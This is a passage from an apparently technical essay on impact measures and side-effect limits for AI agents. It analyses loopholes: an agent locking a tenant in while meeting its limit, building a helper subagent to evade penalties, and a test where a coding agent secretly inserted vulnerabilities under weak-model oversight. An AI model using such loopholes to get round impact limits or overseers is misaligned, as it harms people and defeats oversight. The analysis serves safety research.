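It reports that suitable weights exist if γ is below both 1/2 and *c*/(2 + *c*), which is 1/3 for *c* = 1, and proposes clipping the rewards otherwise. The requirement is actually stricter, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄, which makes the sum more than 4α₄, while the margin for impact is less than *c* · α₄. Suitable weights therefore exist only if γ is below *c*/(8 + *c*), which is 1/9 for *c* = 1 and about 0.001 for *c* = 0.01. An agent with such a low discount factor gives very little weight to future rewards.

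The paper's bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of steps *T*, because it multiplies the errors in learning and planning by 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹. At γ = 0.1, this factor is about 1.1 billion after ten steps, so the bound is informative only if the errors are almost zero.

### Adjusting the weight during operation

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids choosing a weight in advance. Several overseers score each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious baseline action. After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

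λ_new = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the loss rate the designer is willing to accept and η is the size of the adjustment. A bad outcome raises the weight and a harmless one lowers it slightly. The paper proves that after *n* steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always takes the baseline action. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above 0. An appendix relaxes the second condition to cover only harmful actions. If a harmful action had no penalty, no weight could deter it.

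The method stayed close to its targets in a test with 300 software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers. With a target of 5 per cent, the system deployed vulnerable patches in 5.0 per cent of cases and solved 14.3 per cent of the problems. Always taking the most cautious patch solved 12.0 per cent, and always taking the most thorough one solved 29.0 per cent but deployed vulnerable patches 55 per cent of the time.

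A target of 5 per cent still allowed about 15 vulnerable patches. That may be acceptable for mistakes that someone can correct, but an average is a poor guide to damage that can happen only once. If the agent destroys something irreplaceable on its first step and causes no further loss, its average after 100 steps is 1 per cent, well within the target. The update also keeps adjusting the agent's caution by trial and error. With α = 0.05, a loss raises the weight by 0.95η, and 19 harmless steps lower it by the same amount. The paper acknowledges that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommends monitoring individual actions as well.

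Setting α to 0 doesn't turn the average into a hard limit. The weight then never falls, but with λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the bound still permits a total loss of 11 before the agent becomes cautious enough. Starting the weight at λ̄ would prevent even the first loss, but the agent would only ever take the baseline action.

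## Meeting the limit while still removing people's options

Even with an accurate world model and a valid certificate, a policy can satisfy a hard limit at every step and still leave people worse off. The limit applies to what the agent could attain, and people can lose options that the agent keeps.

### The locked bedroom

Suppose a tenant is reading in her bedroom, and the model correctly predicts that she will stay there until the robot calls her to dinner. The robot locks the door from the outside and keeps the key. It can unlock the door in one step, which restores the baseline state exactly. With γ = 0.9, the unreachability score is therefore 0.1. Neither relative reachability nor the scaled loss for any reward function with values between 0 and 1 can exceed 0.1. Without discounting, all of these are 0.

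The tenant has lost much more. She could have reached the hall in one step, a reachability of 0.9, but now she can't reach it at all. Her own reachability, averaged over two goals (being in the bedroom and being in the hall), falls from 0.95 to 0.5.

Adding goals to the auxiliary set doesn't help. If "the tenant is in the hall" is added, the robot can still achieve it by unlocking the door and calling her, so this goal counts as preserved too.

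*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes this criticism of attainable utility and future tasks. It instead uses a harm-based score that takes the lowest value among the people affected, but people have to list the harms in advance. The harms listed in its experiments were mainly poisoning and unanswered requests for water. The robot could still lock the bedroom unless somebody had listed confinement. The guarantee also depends on a complete description of the possible situations. When two requests came at once, judgements certified for single requests permitted actions that should have been forbidden.

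Yang, Cakmak and colleagues extend the criticism to relative reachability in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), pointing out that a state can remain accessible only because someone else makes it so. They tested assistants trained to increase one user's influence over a grid by moving boxes. Depending on the conditions, a bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated grids. These assistants had no side-effects limit, so the figures show how easily helping one person can reduce another's influence, but they don't measure how often a limit would fail.

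On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan asked Turner why attainable utility measures the robot's abilities when a broken vase is a loss to its owner. Turner replied that the robot's actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and it can still do what they want, its abilities limit how much value they can lose. He added that a robot's abilities don't always match its owner's, since it might be able to drink more coffee per minute.

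This argument works if the agent eventually learns the true reward, as the delayed-correction model by Turner and colleagues assumes. In the bedroom example, this condition holds only if the tenant can call the robot and its policy then unlocks the door. A verifier could check this, but only as a separate property, because no bound on the robot's own options implies it.

### Modelling what people can do

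The more direct repair is to calculate what the tenant could attain. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) adopts a formula by Heitzig and Potham for a person's ability to attain a goal *g*:

C(s, g) = 1 if *g* holds in *s*, and otherwise γ · E[C(next state, g)]

If the process ends without *g*, the value is 0. The formula resembles discounted reachability, but the expectation assumes that the person pursues *g* as a given model predicts, rather than by the best possible policy. If the robot's policy leaves the door locked, the tenant's ability to reach the hall is 0.

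To check a finished robot policy, the verifier then solves two sets of linear equations for each person and goal, one for the policy and one for the baseline in which the robot does nothing. It doesn't need to compute a maximum. Five people with 20 goals each would require 200 solutions. It is harder to obtain a model of how each person would pursue each goal, including goals they have never pursued.

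The verifier can't avoid this by assuming that people act optimally, because that gives only an upper bound on their ability, which can hide a loss after the robot acts. Suppose a spare key is hidden in the bedroom, and a perfect planner could find it and reach the hall in five steps. The verifier would then calculate the tenant's ability as 0.9⁵ = 0.59, but it is 0 if she doesn't know about the key.

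Yang and colleagues use a different measure, the mutual information between a person's next few actions and the resulting state, which is roughly how much knowing the actions helps predict the state. If the tenant leaves the bedroom half the time, the measure falls from 1 bit to 0 when the robot locks the door. But the calculation uses her predicted behaviour. If she is predicted to stay in her room, the measure is 0 whether or not the door is locked, so locking her in doesn't count as a loss.

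A specification also has to combine the results for different goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes axioms under which each goal contributes C^ζ, where C is the person's probability of attaining it and ζ is greater than 1. Goals that the person can't attain add nothing to the total, whereas they would lower an average. However, the formula can score one certain option above two uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, a person who can reach each of two rooms with probability ½ scores 0.5, while someone who can reach one for certain and never the other scores 1. A robot could therefore raise the score by guaranteeing access to one room and locking the other for good. To prevent this, a specification would have to compare each goal with its baseline before adding up the losses.

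### A second robot that acts for the first

A robot that leaves people's doors alone could still get around a limit on its own actions. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020, most fully in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, that an agent could build a second agent to act for it while its own measured abilities stayed the same. His examples use grids with coloured buttons, but the construction also works in the six-state vase model.

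Suppose the robot is at A with the vase intact and can build a helper robot from parts within reach. Either robot earns the task reward by reaching B. The first robot programs the helper to wait one turn, shut down permanently if the first robot moves during that turn, and otherwise go straight to B.

1. While the first robot builds the helper, it stays at A and the vase stays intact. It could attain exactly as much as if it had done nothing, so each step scores 0.
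2. Activating the helper also scores 0. Both relative reachability and attainable utility assume that the robot would now start pursuing whichever goal is being measured. If that requires moving, the helper switches off. If the goal is to keep the vase intact, the robot can move to C, which also stops the helper in time.
3. The first robot then does nothing. With the stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing always scores 0.
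4. The helper goes to B and breaks the vase.

The calculation assumes that the goals are the six original states, or rewards that depend only on them. If the condition of the helper's parts also counted, building the helper would have a nonzero score. But if the helper could dismantle itself on request, building it would only cause a delay, and without discounting the score would again be 0.

The detour in the vase model is so short that building a helper would waste time. In Armstrong's grids, the route that avoids a penalty is a long corridor, so the agent gains by building a helper whenever that takes less time than going down the corridor.

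Inaction rollouts close this loophole. In the rollout, the first robot does nothing after activating the helper, which is also what it really does, so it cannot program the helper to behave well only in the calculation. If the rollout used some other policy, the first robot could still program the helper to preserve that robot's options only while it followed that policy.

A baseline that runs from the start also detects the broken vase, with a relative reachability score of 0.452. Under that baseline, Armstrong finds that a limit on losses still holds when the agent can build helpers, but a limit on gains does not.

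He tests the limit on losses with a robot that has the only set of legs and can build a helper robot. The auxiliary reward is given once, when either robot first presses a red button. If the first robot gives its legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the button and is penalized. If the helper presses the button for it, the reward is no longer available, which is also a loss. The first robot can avoid the penalty by building a helper that obeys its orders, because it can still get the button pressed.

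To get around a limit on gains, the first robot needs a helper it can't command. The first robot stays at home, at the same distance from the red button, while the helper takes a short corridor past the button. If the helper obeyed the first robot's shouted orders, the helper's position next to the button would count as one of the first robot's own abilities.

Relative reachability counts only losses, so this part of the argument doesn't affect it. Attainable utility in its usual form also counts gains, partly to stop agents from accumulating power. Armstrong concludes that helpers mostly defeat this purpose. To meet the limit on both losses and gains, the helper would have to obey orders but always take as long to reach the button as the first robot would originally have needed.

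### Replies and possible repairs

Turner called this the main open problem left in measuring impact, in a reply to *Appendix*, an earlier post by Armstrong with a similar example. He then proposed replacing the auxiliary set with the agent's own task reward and penalising only increases in how much of it the agent could attain. A helper that made the task easier would then raise the penalty. Armstrong objected that the helper could disable the agent, so that none of the agent's actions made any difference, and then pursue the task without restriction. The proposal has a more basic fault as a specification, because a task reward that ignores the vase gives the agent no reason to protect it.

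Another commenter on Armstrong's full argument suggested that the loophole exists because the measure doesn't distinguish people from helpers. The commenter thought a robust measure would need details of the particular environment, much as a child's age affects who is responsible for a vase the child breaks. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was the wrong concept. The SafeLife results give his first point some support, but they show only how trained agents behaved, while a verifier would have to rule out every policy that exploits a helper.

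One repair would be to add the helper's abilities to those of the robot that built it. The verifier would then need a rule for deciding which objects are agents. Armstrong compares the helper to a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the button. Neither can turn, the boulder because of its momentum and the helper because of its program, so it is unclear why only one should count as able to press the button.

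A simpler approach is to treat the helper as part of the environment and count every loss since the start, whichever robot causes it. This requires no definition of an agent, but the world model must include the helper's parts and every program the first robot could install. A helper with 20 bits of program memory multiplies the number of states by about a million. If the model leaves out construction, the proof does not cover helpers.

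Forbidding the robot to build anything would keep the model small, but it would not restore a limit on gains. Armstrong argues more broadly that an agent can evade such a limit by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that could lock its steering might roll past the red button without ever being able to turn towards it. The lost steering would count against a limit on losses.

### Options that cost too much

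Suppose the robot drops the house keys down a drain and can get them back in one step by paying a plumber £1,000. With γ = 0.9, the relative reachability score is at most 0.1, the same limit as if the keys were on a table one step away. Because discounting counts only time, Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for other costs.

One way to account for the cost of reaching a goal is to subtract it from the goal's discounted reachability, with a minimum of 0. If recovering the keys costs £1,000, and that counts as 0.5, the value of recovering them falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The verifier solves as many problems as before. It can also keep the quick test for reversible steps, because the loss is at most the unreachability score plus the cost of returning, here 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. But somebody has to assign a cost to every action and decide how much a pound is worth compared with a lost option.

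Adding the money to the world model avoids the need for that exchange rate. Suppose the household has £10,000, counted in units of £100, which the robot can spend but not replace. With the keys either in hand or lost, the model has 202 states. Without discounting, a permanent loss of the keys scores 0.5. If the plumber can recover them for £1,000, the robot loses access only to the ten states in which it has the keys and more than £9,000, so the score is 10/202, or about 0.05. A £100 grocery order scores about 0.01, so the limit must allow ordinary spending. In a larger model, tracking the money would multiply the number of states by 101, and each further resource, such as fuel or a person's time, would multiply it again.

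Relative reachability counts an option as reachable even if another rule forbids the only way to reach it. For example, if the robot could recover the keys only by breaking through a neighbour's wall, they would still count as recoverable. The designer can exclude forbidden actions from the calculation, but has to fix the list of exclusions before computing any scores, since removing an action can change the scores.
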